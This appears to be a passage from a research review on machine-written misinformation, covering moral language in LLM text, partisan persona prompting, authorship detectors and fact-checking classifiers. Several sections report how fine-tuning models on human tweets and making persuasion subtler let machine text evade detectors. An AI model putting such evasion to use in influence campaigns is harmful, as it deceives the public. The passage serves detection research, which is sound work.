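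> The band denies that its music is "cruel" to ducks.

Many moral words also have ordinary uses. "The village fair is in the care of the parish clerk" contains "fair" and "care" but makes no moral point. In American political claims, the obvious problem is "health care", which can make a dispute about insurance premiums look like an expression of compassion.

MoralBERT detects moral content better than a word list does, but it is still often wrong. On posts similar to its training data, its stronger version had an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for a different moral word list. MoralBERT was best at detecting loyalty (0.64) and weak at detecting authority (0.39), subversion (0.37) and degradation (0.25).

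Performance falls further on text unlike the training data. When Preniqi and colleagues trained the classifier on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination, the average score was 0.24, with 0.15 for authority and 0.08 for betrayal. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes the same kind of drop and attributes it to differences in how often each moral value appears. PolitiFact claims and their LLM-written versions also differ from the training data, so the persona study's moral scores need particular caution.

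The annotators of the Facebook posts agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier can't match human judgment closely if people don't agree with each other.

### Claude used more moral words than people

Carrasco-Farré found an average of 12.09 moral terms in Claude's arguments and 9.91 in those written by people. The table gives the averages for each foundation except betrayal and subversion, which hardly appeared in either set. The last column shows his 95% confidence intervals, widened to correct for the apparent triple counting of texts.

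| Moral terms per argument | People | Claude | Corrected interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.91 | 12.09 | 0.90 to 3.46 |
| Care | 2.99 | 3.44 | −0.12 to 1.02 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.92 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
| Loyalty | 1.73 | 1.81 | −0.32 to 0.48 |
| Authority | 1.40 | 1.80 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Harm | 1.27 | 1.63 | −0.02 to 0.73 |
| Cheating | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
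| Degradation | 0.75 | 0.91 | −0.27 to 0.59 |

Claude calculated that he used significantly more terms for care, fairness, authority, purity, harm and cheating, with no significant difference for loyalty. After the correction, the overall difference is still clear, but cheating is the only foundation whose interval excludes zero. The intervals for fairness, authority and harm only narrowly include zero.

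Length is a bigger problem than the triple counting, because these are raw counts with no reported adjustment for length. Claude used 22% more moral terms than people did, but if its arguments were also 22% longer, both sets would have the same rate of moral terms per word. Such a difference in length is plausible, since people writing for an online experiment may well have stopped short of the 250-word target.

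Claude used more negative moral terms than the human writers, but it also used more positive ones, in almost the same proportion. Vices made up 26% of the moral terms in the human arguments and 28% in Claude's, and harm made up about 13% in both. Carrasco-Farré suggests that Claude's more frequent references to harm and cheating may reflect a strategic use of negative language, but longer texts alone could produce this pattern.

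The use of individual words differs by more than text length can explain. The table gives the published counts and the rate per 100 arguments, which adjusts for the larger number of texts by Claude. The triple counting cancels out in the rates.

| Word | Claude: count | People: count | Claude: per 100 arguments | People: per 100 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 111 | 9 | 16.5 | 1.7 |
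| Protect | 162 | 51 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Dignity | 60 | 9 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Family | 39 | 36 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Country | 24 | 48 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Love | 9 | 30 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Claude also used "integrity" and "inequalities" more often than people did, while people more often wrote "scams", "bullying" and "racism". The words Claude used more are mostly abstract principles, and several of the human ones name particular kinds of wrongdoing. That fits the wider finding that models tend to use abstract nouns, but the evidence is thin for the rarer words. The difference for "bullying" was reported as statistically significant, with three uses by Claude and nine by people, but without the triple counting those figures fall to one and three.

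Claude wrote eight arguments on each of only 28 topics, so the choice of topics may also distort the word counts. A few arguments about lab-grown meat with repeated mentions of animal suffering could account for a good share of the 37 actual uses of "suffering". Counting how many arguments contain each word would be more informative than counting every use.

Claude used more moral terms than people did under all four prompts. The prompt that let it invent facts raised negative moral language more clearly than any other (p < .001), but was the only one that did not significantly raise positive moral language (p = .145). The negative terms that increased were those for harm and cheating. This might be because Claude could invent victims and culprits as well as evidence.

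The result is worth following up because this prompt is the closest to misinformation. But Carrasco-Farré compared each prompt only with the human arguments, so a significant result for one prompt but not another doesn't establish that the two prompts differ. People given the same permission might also have responded the same way.

### Fake headlines and fact-checks

*From Generation to Detection* reports a similar rise in authority-based language in LLM-generated fake news headlines. The study compared about 22,000 real headlines with five equally large sets of fake ones, which were also more negative and toxic. People wrote the real headlines and models wrote the fake ones, so falsehood, authorship and the prompts could all have contributed to these differences. A set of human-written fake headlines would help to separate these causes.

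The clearest counterexample comes from texts that correct misinformation. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, collected 1,498 articles in which fact-checkers explained false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B then wrote explanations of the same claims. The Mformer classifier scored the articles for only two moral foundations, authority and fairness.

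Zhou and colleagues write that the LLM articles scored lower than the human ones on both fairness and authority. Their supplementary table supports this only for fairness, where each model's articles scored about 0.07 lower. On authority, GPT-4's articles scored 0.064 higher than the human ones, and the other two models' articles did not differ significantly from them. The table and the text also contradict each other on a separate measure of power, so at least one of them contains mistakes, and only the fairness result can be relied on.

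Even that result may partly reflect length, because the human articles averaged 765 words and the LLM ones 335. Each article received the score of its highest-scoring paragraph, which gives longer articles more chances of a high score. If one paragraph in ten used strong fairness language, an article of 15 paragraphs would have a 79% chance of containing at least one such paragraph, compared with 52% for an article of seven.

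Still, it would not be surprising if the models used less moral language than the human writers. The prompt asked them to weigh sources, evidence and alternative explanations, none of which requires moral judgment. Readers in the same study described some of the human articles as "angry" or "accusatory". Fact-checkers also quote the claims they reject, so some of the moral words in their articles may come from the misinformation itself.

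### How partisan roles change moral language

In the persona study, Chong and colleagues used MoralBERT to score ten groups (the originals and the claims from each role in each round) on all ten virtues and vices. They report only the highest-scoring group for each virtue or vice. The other 90 scores are not in the main text or the appendices, so the paper gives no full moral profile of any group.

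| Virtue or vice | Highest-scoring group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Democrat, round 3 | 0.264 |
| Care | Democrat, round 3 | 0.183 |
| Cheating | Democrat, round 1 | 0.183 |
| Betrayal | Democrat, round 2 | 0.048 |
| Authority | Republican, round 3 | 0.106 |
| Subversion | Republican, round 3 | 0.013 |
| Loyalty | Moderate, round 3 | 0.018 |
| Harm | Original claims | 0.109 |
| Degradation | Original claims | 0.072 |
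| Purity | Original claims | 0.007 |

The scores are probably the average probabilities that the classifier assigned. The reported standard errors are too small for a score of 0.183 for care to mean that 18.3% of the claims expressed it.

Listing only the top-scoring group on each row makes the results hard to interpret, because one of the ten groups has to come first even if they barely differ. The scores for purity, subversion and loyalty are also so low that the classifier detected almost none of that language in any group. Chong and colleagues suggest that the Moderate's emphasis on loyalty reflects a strategy of downplaying or neutralising a claim, but an average score of 0.018 is weak evidence for that.

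The results only partly fit the theory. As predicted, the Democrat role led on care and fairness, and the Republican role led on authority. But the Republican role did not lead on loyalty or purity, which the theory also associates with conservatives. Chong and colleagues cite earlier research in which liberals relied heavily on harm, yet the original claims scored higher on harm than anything written in the Democrat role. MoralBERT's weakness on some foundations may have hidden part of the expected pattern.

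The harm result is probably the most useful for comparing people and machines. The originals scored highest, so the generated claims used less harm language in every role and round. However, third-round claims from the Democrat role scored higher than the originals on care. This could happen if the model turned accusations of harm into calls for protection, which would also fit the rise in positive claims.

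Claude, by contrast, used more harm terms than people did. The difference may come from the human texts. Fact-checkers select accusations, which are full of harm terms, so a model restating them can easily use fewer. People defending an opinion about lab-grown meat or police cameras use fewer harm terms to begin with, which makes it easier for a model to exceed them.

### Does the moral language come from the model or the role?

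As with sentiment, any real differences between the three roles in the persona study came from the role. The comparison with the human originals is less clear because the model wrote every generated claim in a role. The Moderate role is not a neutral baseline, since its prompt included an instruction to reject extreme views. A fourth set of claims, restated without a role, would show how Llama writes by default.

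The role descriptions also contained moral language. According to the Democrat description, some voters believe that the political system "unfairly favors powerful interests", and it also mentions racism and the rights of workers and minorities. The Republican description refers to "traditional social and family hierarchies", the military and policing. If a model borrowed phrases from these descriptions, its text would score higher on fairness in the Democrat role and on authority in the Republican role.

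However, the party names alone may be enough to produce this framing. When Chong and colleagues removed the descriptions, the average rating for how well the claims suited their role barely fell, from 4.63 to 4.56 out of 5. This suggests that the model already associates particular positions with each party. But GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings, and nobody measured moral language in this test, so it doesn't settle how much of the framing came from the descriptions.

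Other models make similar associations. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave political and other personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B and had them judge moral dilemmas. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. These results match the theory more fully than the persona study's did, perhaps because a dilemma leaves more room for moral reasoning than a 20-word claim about a tax or a hospital.

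Earlier models also showed this effect. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found in 2023 that a model could take on the moral profile of a known political ideology when prompted to. The choice of foundation also affected a separate donation task, in which models told to prioritise harm donated 39% less than those told to prioritise loyalty.

A model may also adopt a role without being explicitly told to. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person writing the prompt. A researcher who supplies a strongly partisan claim might therefore get partisan moral language back even if the prompt names no party.

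The assigned party role thus appears to determine which moral concerns a model stresses. In the argument study, which is the best evidence on models without a party role, the model's mix of concerns was close to the human one. It remains uncertain whether models also moralise more than people by default, because nobody has yet adjusted the counts for length.

### Real partisans or stereotypes?

A model that writes as a Republican could be imitating how Republicans talk or how other people imagine them. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this question by asking six models where each party stood and comparing the answers with what Democrats and Republicans had reported about themselves. The self-reports came from moral questionnaires filled in by 919 people and from ten questions in the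 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

Their test for exaggeration uses a simple formula, which applies to questions where Republicans score higher than Democrats:

> predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

If γ is 0, the prediction is exactly right. If γ is positive, the prediction exaggerates a real difference, which psychologists call a stereotype with a "kernel of truth". For example, suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With a γ of 0.5, the model would place Republicans at 7.5 − 1.5, or 6, which is right about which party scored higher but exaggerates the gap.

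Jeoung and colleagues found that the models often got the direction of the parties' positions right but exaggerated them, and did so more than people who answered the same questions about the parties. Warning a model about the exaggeration reduced it but did not eliminate it. On the moral questionnaire, the size of the exaggeration varied between foundations. Llama 3 8B departed from the general pattern, which matters here because the persona study used a close relative of that model.

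Placing a party on a scale is also different from writing a claim in its voice, but the persona study gives some reason to suspect stereotypes in the claims. Its Democrat description covers voters who disagree with each other, including older ones who want a stronger military and younger ones who want to shrink it. Its Republican description includes both business-friendly conservatives and people who want higher taxes on the rich. A single short claim can't represent all of them, so the easiest thing for a model to write is something typical of the party. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also cites evidence that models' moral answers vary less than people's.

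The human ratings in the persona study can't be used to answer the question. The 30 graduates, who lived in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, also rated how well each claim matched its role, and most ratings were high. But they saw a summary of the role description next to each claim, and a stereotyped claim would match that summary at least as well as something a real Republican had said.

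The original claims offer a better test because Chong and colleagues recorded who made each one. They could use MoralBERT to score the claims by Democratic and Republican politicians separately, then compare each group with the claims the LLM wrote in the matching role. If the gap between the roles were much wider than the gap between the politicians, the LLM would be exaggerating how differently the parties talk about morality. Restating the same claims in both roles might itself widen the gap, so the comparison should also cover claims on matching topics.

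## Telling machine-written from human-written misinformation

The differences described so far are mostly between averages. A model's articles may be more positive than people's on average, yet many individual articles from the two groups will have the same positivity score. Authorship detection is the harder task of deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a particular text.

### How a style-based detector works

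A developer can make this easier by watermarking a model, which means building a hidden statistical pattern into everything it writes. Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems*, point out that this needs the developer's cooperation, which somebody running a model for malicious purposes won't give. Detectors therefore usually have only the text to go on. Building one from style features takes five steps:

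1. Collect texts whose authors are known, and compute each text's features, such as its grade level, type-token ratio and share of angry words.
2. Put the features on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Train a classifier on most of the texts, which means adjusting its settings until its answers match the known authors as closely as possible.
4. Test it on texts that played no part in the training.
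5. Test it again on other models, topics and lengths.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

> s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …
>
> probability that a machine wrote the text = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

Suppose b₀ is 0 and training has produced weights of −2 for grade level and +1 for vocabulary. A text one standard deviation below average in grade level and half a standard deviation above average in vocabulary gets a total of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of machine authorship.

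Researchers mainly report accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly, and AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

### High accuracy in the rewriting study

Jaeger and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on a random 80% of their 1,000 false articles and tested them on the other 200. All five were more than 93% accurate. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and labelled 96% of the test articles correctly. An ensemble that averaged the probabilities from all five had the highest AUC. The researchers also measured how well each feature alone separates machine-written from human-written articles.

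| What the classification uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| All features (ensemble) | 0.992 |
| Coleman-Liau index alone | 0.952 |
| Type-token ratio alone | 0.864 |
| Flesch reading ease alone | 0.838 |
| Most emotion features, each alone | About 0.5 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the Coleman-Liau index. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUC of 0.952 means a single cut-off would label about 88% of the articles correctly. The other features together would then add only about eight percentage points.

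An accuracy of 96% on 200 test articles means that 192 were classified correctly, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 99%. The random forest beat logistic regression by only four articles, so the ranking of the classifiers is weak evidence of which is better.

A more serious concern is that each ChatGPT article has a human-written original, and Jaeger and colleagues do not mention keeping each pair together when they split the data. In a random split, about four in five test articles would have had their counterpart in the training set. This could raise accuracy if a classifier learned to exploit similarities within pairs, or lower it because the counterpart always has the opposite label. Either way, the result does not cleanly measure how well the classifiers work on new stories.

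The study also stops at the fourth step. All the machine articles came from one model and one prompt, and the study did not test the classifiers on an outside collection. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that simple features are enough for effective detection, but the evidence supports that only for ChatGPT's rewrites under this prompt. If leftover web text inflated the Coleman-Liau scores of the human articles, the classifiers may have learned to separate files with leftover text from clean ones. They would then fail on human-written articles that had been cleaned.

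### Stricter tests of rewritten text

The closest available check comes from Persuaficial, a benchmark published in January 2026. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) took persuasive passages from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and governments, and arguments on Reddit. Language models then produced new versions in four ways, from close paraphrase to free writing from a one-sentence summary.

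In an appendix, they tested whether classifiers could use 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation to tell 1,500 English passages from GPT-4.1 Mini's versions of them. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they kept each original and its counterpart together in either the training set or the test set.

| What GPT-4.1 Mini did | Accuracy at identifying the author |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased the passage | 74% to 76% |
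| Made its persuasion stronger | 83% to 85% |
| Made its persuasion subtler | 84% to 87% |
| Wrote freely from a summary | 97% to 98% |

The more freedom the model had, the easier its text was to identify. Length may have contributed to this, because the freely written English texts averaged 60 words, about half the length of the others.

The two middle rows are the most similar to the rewriting study, and their accuracy is around ten percentage points lower. The passages were much shorter than news articles, which gives a classifier less to measure. But Shan and colleagues used longer documents, including whole encyclopedia pages, and their 14 style features still separated human text from machine-edited text with an AUC of only 0.80, compared with 0.97 for human text against text that a model wrote from scratch. Some of their edits were light, so this isn't an exact comparison either. Still,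 0.992 is a surprisingly high AUC for rewritten text, which strengthens the suspicion that something about the prompt or the files made ChatGPT's articles unusually easy to spot.

Machine editing leaves traces that the style features miss. On the same edited texts, Shan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.97 with EditLens, a neural network that estimates from the raw text how much a model has edited it. However, EditLens was worse than the style features at telling edited text from fully generated text.

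Shan and colleagues also examined which features remain useful across models and types of text. They ranked the features in 14 conditions: one for each of five types of text, one for each of eight models, and one with everything combined. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 conditions, and the entropy of the word frequencies in 12. The two readability formulas they included were neither important nor stable in the main experiment, although readability mattered more for GPT-5.4-mini. They did not test Coleman-Liau, but a detector that depends mainly on a readability score, as in the rewriting study, still seems unlikely to transfer well to other models and types of text.

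### Persuasion detection is a different task

In the main experiment on Persuaficial, Modzelewski and colleagues asked four language models whether each text was persuasive, not whether a person or a machine had written it. Each test combined 500 unpersuasive texts by people with 500 persuasive texts, which were either the human originals or one set of machine versions. Any change in the score between tests therefore came from the persuasive texts.

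On average, the detectors' F1 score on the English texts changed as follows, relative to their score on human-written persuasion:

| Kind of machine text | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.7% |
| Stronger persuasion | +5.3% |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.4% |
| Written freely from a summary | +9.8% |

Overt machine persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion, while subtle machine persuasion was harder. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. How much harder the subtle texts were to detect depended heavily on the detector. On the English news passages, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 for the human texts to 0.40 for the subtle machine-written ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65.

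Human annotators checked a sample of 400 generated texts and found that nearly 98% met the requirements for persuasion, so a loss of persuasiveness is probably not the main reason the detectors missed subtle versions. The detectors may have missed some because they were instructed to answer "no" whenever they were not fully sure. With a less cautious instruction, they might have caught more of the subtle texts but also raised more false alarms.

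The two experiments show that detecting persuasion and detecting machine writing are different tasks that need separate names. Making persuasion subtler hid it from the persuasion detectors, but left the text easier to identify as machine-written than a plain paraphrase was, probably because a model has to change more of the wording to tone a passage down.

### Models trained to write like people

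All of these tests used models in their standard form. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned four models by training them further on ordinary tweets, then had both the standard and fine-tuned versions write posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and COVID-19. They compared these posts with 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022. The posts took sides but were not necessarily false.

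The table shows how much GPT-4o's posts differed from the human ones on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means GPT-4o's posts scored higher.

| Feature | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

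Adding 1 to one of these numbers and halving the result gives an AUC. Emoji counts alone would have separated standard GPT-4o from people with an AUC of 0.96, about as good as Coleman-Liau in the rewriting study. After fine-tuning, the AUC dropped to about 0.53. Most other differences shrank too, but hashtag use went from too high in the standard model to too low in the fine-tuned one.

Dawkins and colleagues then tested several detectors, as well as 250 human participants.

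| Who or what judged the posts | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Neural classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is the ideal case for a detector, because it assumes access to many posts known to come from the model. Somebody running an influence campaign would presumably keep a fine-tuned model private. When the researchers trained the same classifier on posts from standard GPT-4o and tested it on the fine-tuned version, its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as chance. Even training on closely related fine-tuned models reduced accuracy by several points. This supports the earlier warning by Kumarage and colleagues that detectors tend to fit their training data and need retraining for each new model.

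Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, appear at first to disagree. They had nine openly available models reply to messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and tried to make the replies more human with fine-tuning and other methods. A neural classifier still identified 70% to 80% of texts correctly, and fine-tuning made some models' replies easier to detect.

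The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Pagan and colleagues trained each classifier on replies from the model they were testing, which corresponds to the ideal case in the tweet study. In that case, the tweet study's accuracy for fine-tuned models ranged from about 72% to 86%. Both studies find that imitation reduces the differences without removing them, at least when the detector is trained on output from the model being tested. They differ on how reliably fine-tuning helps, possibly because they used different models and training methods.

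Pagan and colleagues' findings also differ from the rewriting study's on emotional tone. They found that toxicity was among the features that best identified machine replies, and that differences in positive or negative emotion often persisted after they had adjusted the models. The task probably explains the difference, since ChatGPT could carry over the emotional content of a complete article, while the models on social media had to generate a new reaction to a message. Emotion may therefore be a useful sign of machine authorship in conversation but a poor one in rewritten news.

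### Why most flagged posts could be human-written

The test sets in these experiments are usually half human-written and half machine-written. Real collections of misinformation have different proportions, which greatly changes how likely it is that a flagged text is machine-written.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speculation*, estimated how much machine-written text there is in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts matched to claims that professionals have fact-checked. Their detectors flagged 1.85% of the posts from 2023. Suppose that this is the true share, and that a classifier is right 96% of the time on human and machine posts alike. In 10,000 posts:

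- 185 are machine-written, and the classifier flags about 178 of them.
- 9,815 are human-written, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of them, or about 393.

Of the 571 flagged posts, only 31% are machine-written. The general formula, for a classifier with the same accuracy on both groups, is:

> share of flags that are correct = (prevalence × accuracy) / (prevalence × accuracy + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − accuracy))

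| Share of posts that are machine-written | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1.85% | 31% |
| 2.15% | 35% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 96% |

If 1.85% of posts are machine-written, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one human post in 500 for 90% of its flags to be correct. None of the style-based classifiers described here comes close to that rate.

The second row uses a newer figure from Macko and colleagues, who found machine text in 2.15% of the MultiClaim posts from 2024, which run only through March. In a separate sample of posts about the US election, the share rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in November. Those posts were not selected for being false, so their share reflects political discussion more than misinformation. Both figures are at least two years old as of late 2026, and the current share is probably higher. If so, flags would be more reliable than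 in the worked example, provided detectors work as well on text from newer models.

Because machine-written posts are rare, false alarms probably also inflate the prevalence estimate. The same detectors flagged 0.93% of the MultiClaim posts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A few of those may have been machine translations, but most were probably false alarms. If false alarms continued at the same rate, they made up about half of the posts flagged in 2023.

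Macko and colleagues argue that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts must be machine-written or machine-modified, because at least 93% of their detectors' flags were correct on labelled test collections. But machines wrote at least half of the texts in those collections. Where machine text is rare, a much larger share of the same detectors' flags will be wrong.

The estimate may nevertheless be about right, because the detectors also miss many machine texts. On labelled social media posts they caught only about half. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

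> (1.85% − 0.93%) / (0.50 − 0.0093) ≈ 1.9%

The same correction raises the 2024 figure from 2.15% to about 2.5%. These numbers are rough because the error rates measured in 2021 and on the test collection may not apply to later posts. A looser method in the same study gave a 2023 share of anywhere from 1.5% to 15%.

### Machine-written text is not necessarily false

A detector's flag, even when correct, shows only that a machine wrote the text. Macko and colleagues ran their detectors on news articles about American elections, each labeled real or fake, and flagged 2.61% of the real articles and 3.27% of the fake ones. If half the articles in such a collection were fake, a flag would raise the chance that an article was fake from 50% to just 56%. A filter that removed every flagged article would leave nearly 97% of the fake ones in place.

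The gap looks wider in MultiClaim, with 1.36% of posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true. However, only 786 posts were rated true, so 0.76% is about six posts. Macko and colleagues conclude that their results do not show significantly more use of LLMs for disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

People use LLMs to translate their writing or correct their grammar, and *Echoes of Automation* (2025) describes increasing use by news organisations. Dawkins and colleagues note that detectors may produce more false alarms for some groups, including people with different language skills. Treating machine-like text as suspect could therefore harm people writing in a second language most, whether or not they used an LLM.

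Authorship can matter even when nothing in the text is false. Dawkins and colleagues give the example of astroturfing, in which somebody fakes widespread public support. A thousand posts opposing a new road might contain only sincere-sounding opinions, but they would be deceptive if one person had generated them all. Fact-checking would not expose this, but authorship detection might, especially alongside evidence about the accounts and how they coordinate. Kumarage and colleagues likewise treat detecting machine-written text and working out the intent behind it as separate tasks.

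Experiments with readers should also keep the two questions apart. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news texts on two scales, one for whether a person or a machine had written the text and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. The participants could not reliably tell machine writing from human writing for any of the six models tested. They averaged only about two judgments each, so the study could have missed a slight ability like the one readers showed with standard GPT-4o's tweets.

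Fake-news detectors can also mistake machine-written text for misinformation. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes earlier research in which detectors labelled real news as fake after an LLM had paraphrased it.

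## How fact-checking classifiers cope with machine-written claims

Veracity detection means deciding whether a claim is true or false, whoever wrote it. Some systems compare the claim with evidence, but many others use only the text, so they rely on its topic, its wording and what they learned in training. An authorship classifier should learn style, but style can mislead a veracity classifier because anyone can state the same false claim in a different style.

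### How a classifier learns style instead of truth

Suppose a training set has 100 false articles, 90 of them angry, and 100 true ones, 90 of them calm. A classifier that labels every angry article false and every calm one true gets 180 of the 200 right, so it appears to detect falsehood with 90% accuracy. If a language model then rewrites all 200 articles in a calm tone without changing their claims, the classifier labels them all true. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and it misses every false article.

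*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on an extreme change in how vocabulary related to truth, using 16 collections of true and false texts. A Llama model rewrote the texts in either simple or complex words. In the training data, one kind of vocabulary appeared mainly in false texts and the other in true ones, and the test data reversed the pairing. BERT, a small language model often used for classification, averaged 78.1% accuracy under normal conditions and 7.0% after the reversal. That is far below chance, which means BERT had learned to sort texts by vocabulary.

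When the shortcut was sentiment, a similar classifier became up to 26.7% better at labelling unrelated texts as positive or negative, without being trained to do so. The classifiers also became more confident as their accuracy fell, so users would not have noticed the problem from the confidence scores.

The scores of two LLMs that were prompted, not trained on these collections, hardly changed. Llama 3 fell from 58.8% to 56.9% in the vocabulary test. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that LLMs pick up deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that these models never saw the misleading training data, so they had no shortcut to learn. They were also not very accurate to begin with.

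The experiment shows how badly a classifier can fail, but it does not measure how often such failures happen in practice. In real datasets, style is seldom so closely correlated with truth, and real misinformation is unlikely to reverse that correlation so completely.

### Three studies in which accuracy fell

The largest drop in performance on machine-written claims was in the persona study. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned six small language models to label claims as true, half-true or false, and prompted GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to do the same. The table shows some of their macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score about 33 if the labels were equally common.

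| Classifier | Original claims | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa V3 Large, fine-tuned | 71.7 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
| BERT Base, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt with examples | 69.1 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt without examples | 68.4 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt without examples | 61.2 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 43.0 |

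DeBERTa was the best classifier on the original claims, but it lost half its score in the first round and ended up close to random guessing. Scores then stayed roughly flat. Chong and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are vulnerable to changes in style. They cite *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), in which restyling articles lowered the F1 scores of fake-news detectors by up to 38%.

In the Portuguese study, Rodrigues and colleagues trained an existing type of fake-news classifier on human-written news and tested it on articles by people and by LLMs. The classifier used each article's words, a sentiment score, and counts of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It had no evidence to check the claims against.

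| | Human-written | LLM-written |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 75% |
| False articles missed | 4 of 103 | 36 of 103 |
| True articles wrongly flagged | 10 of 103 | About 15 of 103 |

The last figure in the table follows from the reported accuracy. Most of the extra errors were false articles that the classifier accepted as true. We would expect this if the classifier had learned to associate a casual or angry style with falsehood.

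In the best-known early test, Jiawei Zhou's team ran a classifier called COVID-Twitter-BERT on human-written and GPT-3-written misinformation about the pandemic. According to AIhub, it missed 2 of 500 human-written items and 27 of 500 machine-written ones. That is more than 13 times as many misses, but the classifier still caught about 95% of the machine-written items. Zhou says GPT-3's misinformation was more complex and contained fewer of the keywords that detection tools rely on. These figures cover only false items, so they don't show how often the classifier would flag accurate text.

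### Did style cause the drop?

The persona study is weak evidence that style was the cause, because several other things changed along with it.

Many of the generated claims had drifted in content from their originals (the average similarity in the first round was 0.64 out of 1). Chong and colleagues still checked every version against the evidence PolitiFact had gathered for the original claim, which may not show whether a changed claim is true. They assessed 300 of the claims with an automated tool, which classified 203 as checkable only with a web search and just 28 as checkable as they stood.

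The labels also came from different sources. PolitiFact's journalists rated the original claims, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rated the generated ones. Llama's ratings of the original claims matched the journalists' only about 62% of the time. If its labels for the generated claims were no better, even a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong on about 38% of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. DeBERTa was right about 71% of the original claims. Suppose it stayed exactly that good on the generated claims, and that its mistakes were unrelated to Llama's. The two would then agree when both were right, or when both were wrong and happened to choose the same one of the two remaining labels:

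> expected agreement = 0.71 × 0.62 + (0.29 × 0.38) / 2 ≈ 0.50

Poor labels alone could lower DeBERTa's measured score from 71% to about 50%, without any loss of ability. It actually scored 37.5% in the first round, averaged over the three labels, so poor labels could account for roughly 60% of the drop. This estimate is uncertain because Llama used a longer prompt to label the generated claims, which may have made it more or less accurate, and because shared mistakes would have raised the agreement. But Llama's own score suggests that the labels were poor. Given the same evidence and a simpler prompt, it scored only 44.4 against labels it had produced itself.

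GPT-4o-mini's drop also suggests a cause other than style. It had not been trained on PolitiFact's claims for this task, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them that way, yet it still lost 27 points when prompted without examples. *Beyond Belief* warns that models may recognise claims from fact-checking archives that were in their training data. PolitiFact's verdicts are public, so GPT-4o-mini could have memorised some of them, which would help with the original claims but not much with newly generated ones.

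The labels in the Portuguese study are less of a problem, because the researchers specified whether each machine-written article should be true or false. However, the human-written test articles came from the same collection as the training data, and so probably from many of the same outlets. The 93% may partly reflect the classifier recognising those outlets' habits. The study lacks a test on false human-written articles from outlets the classifier had never seen. If it missed a third of those too, the problem would be unfamiliar writing, whether by a person or a machine.

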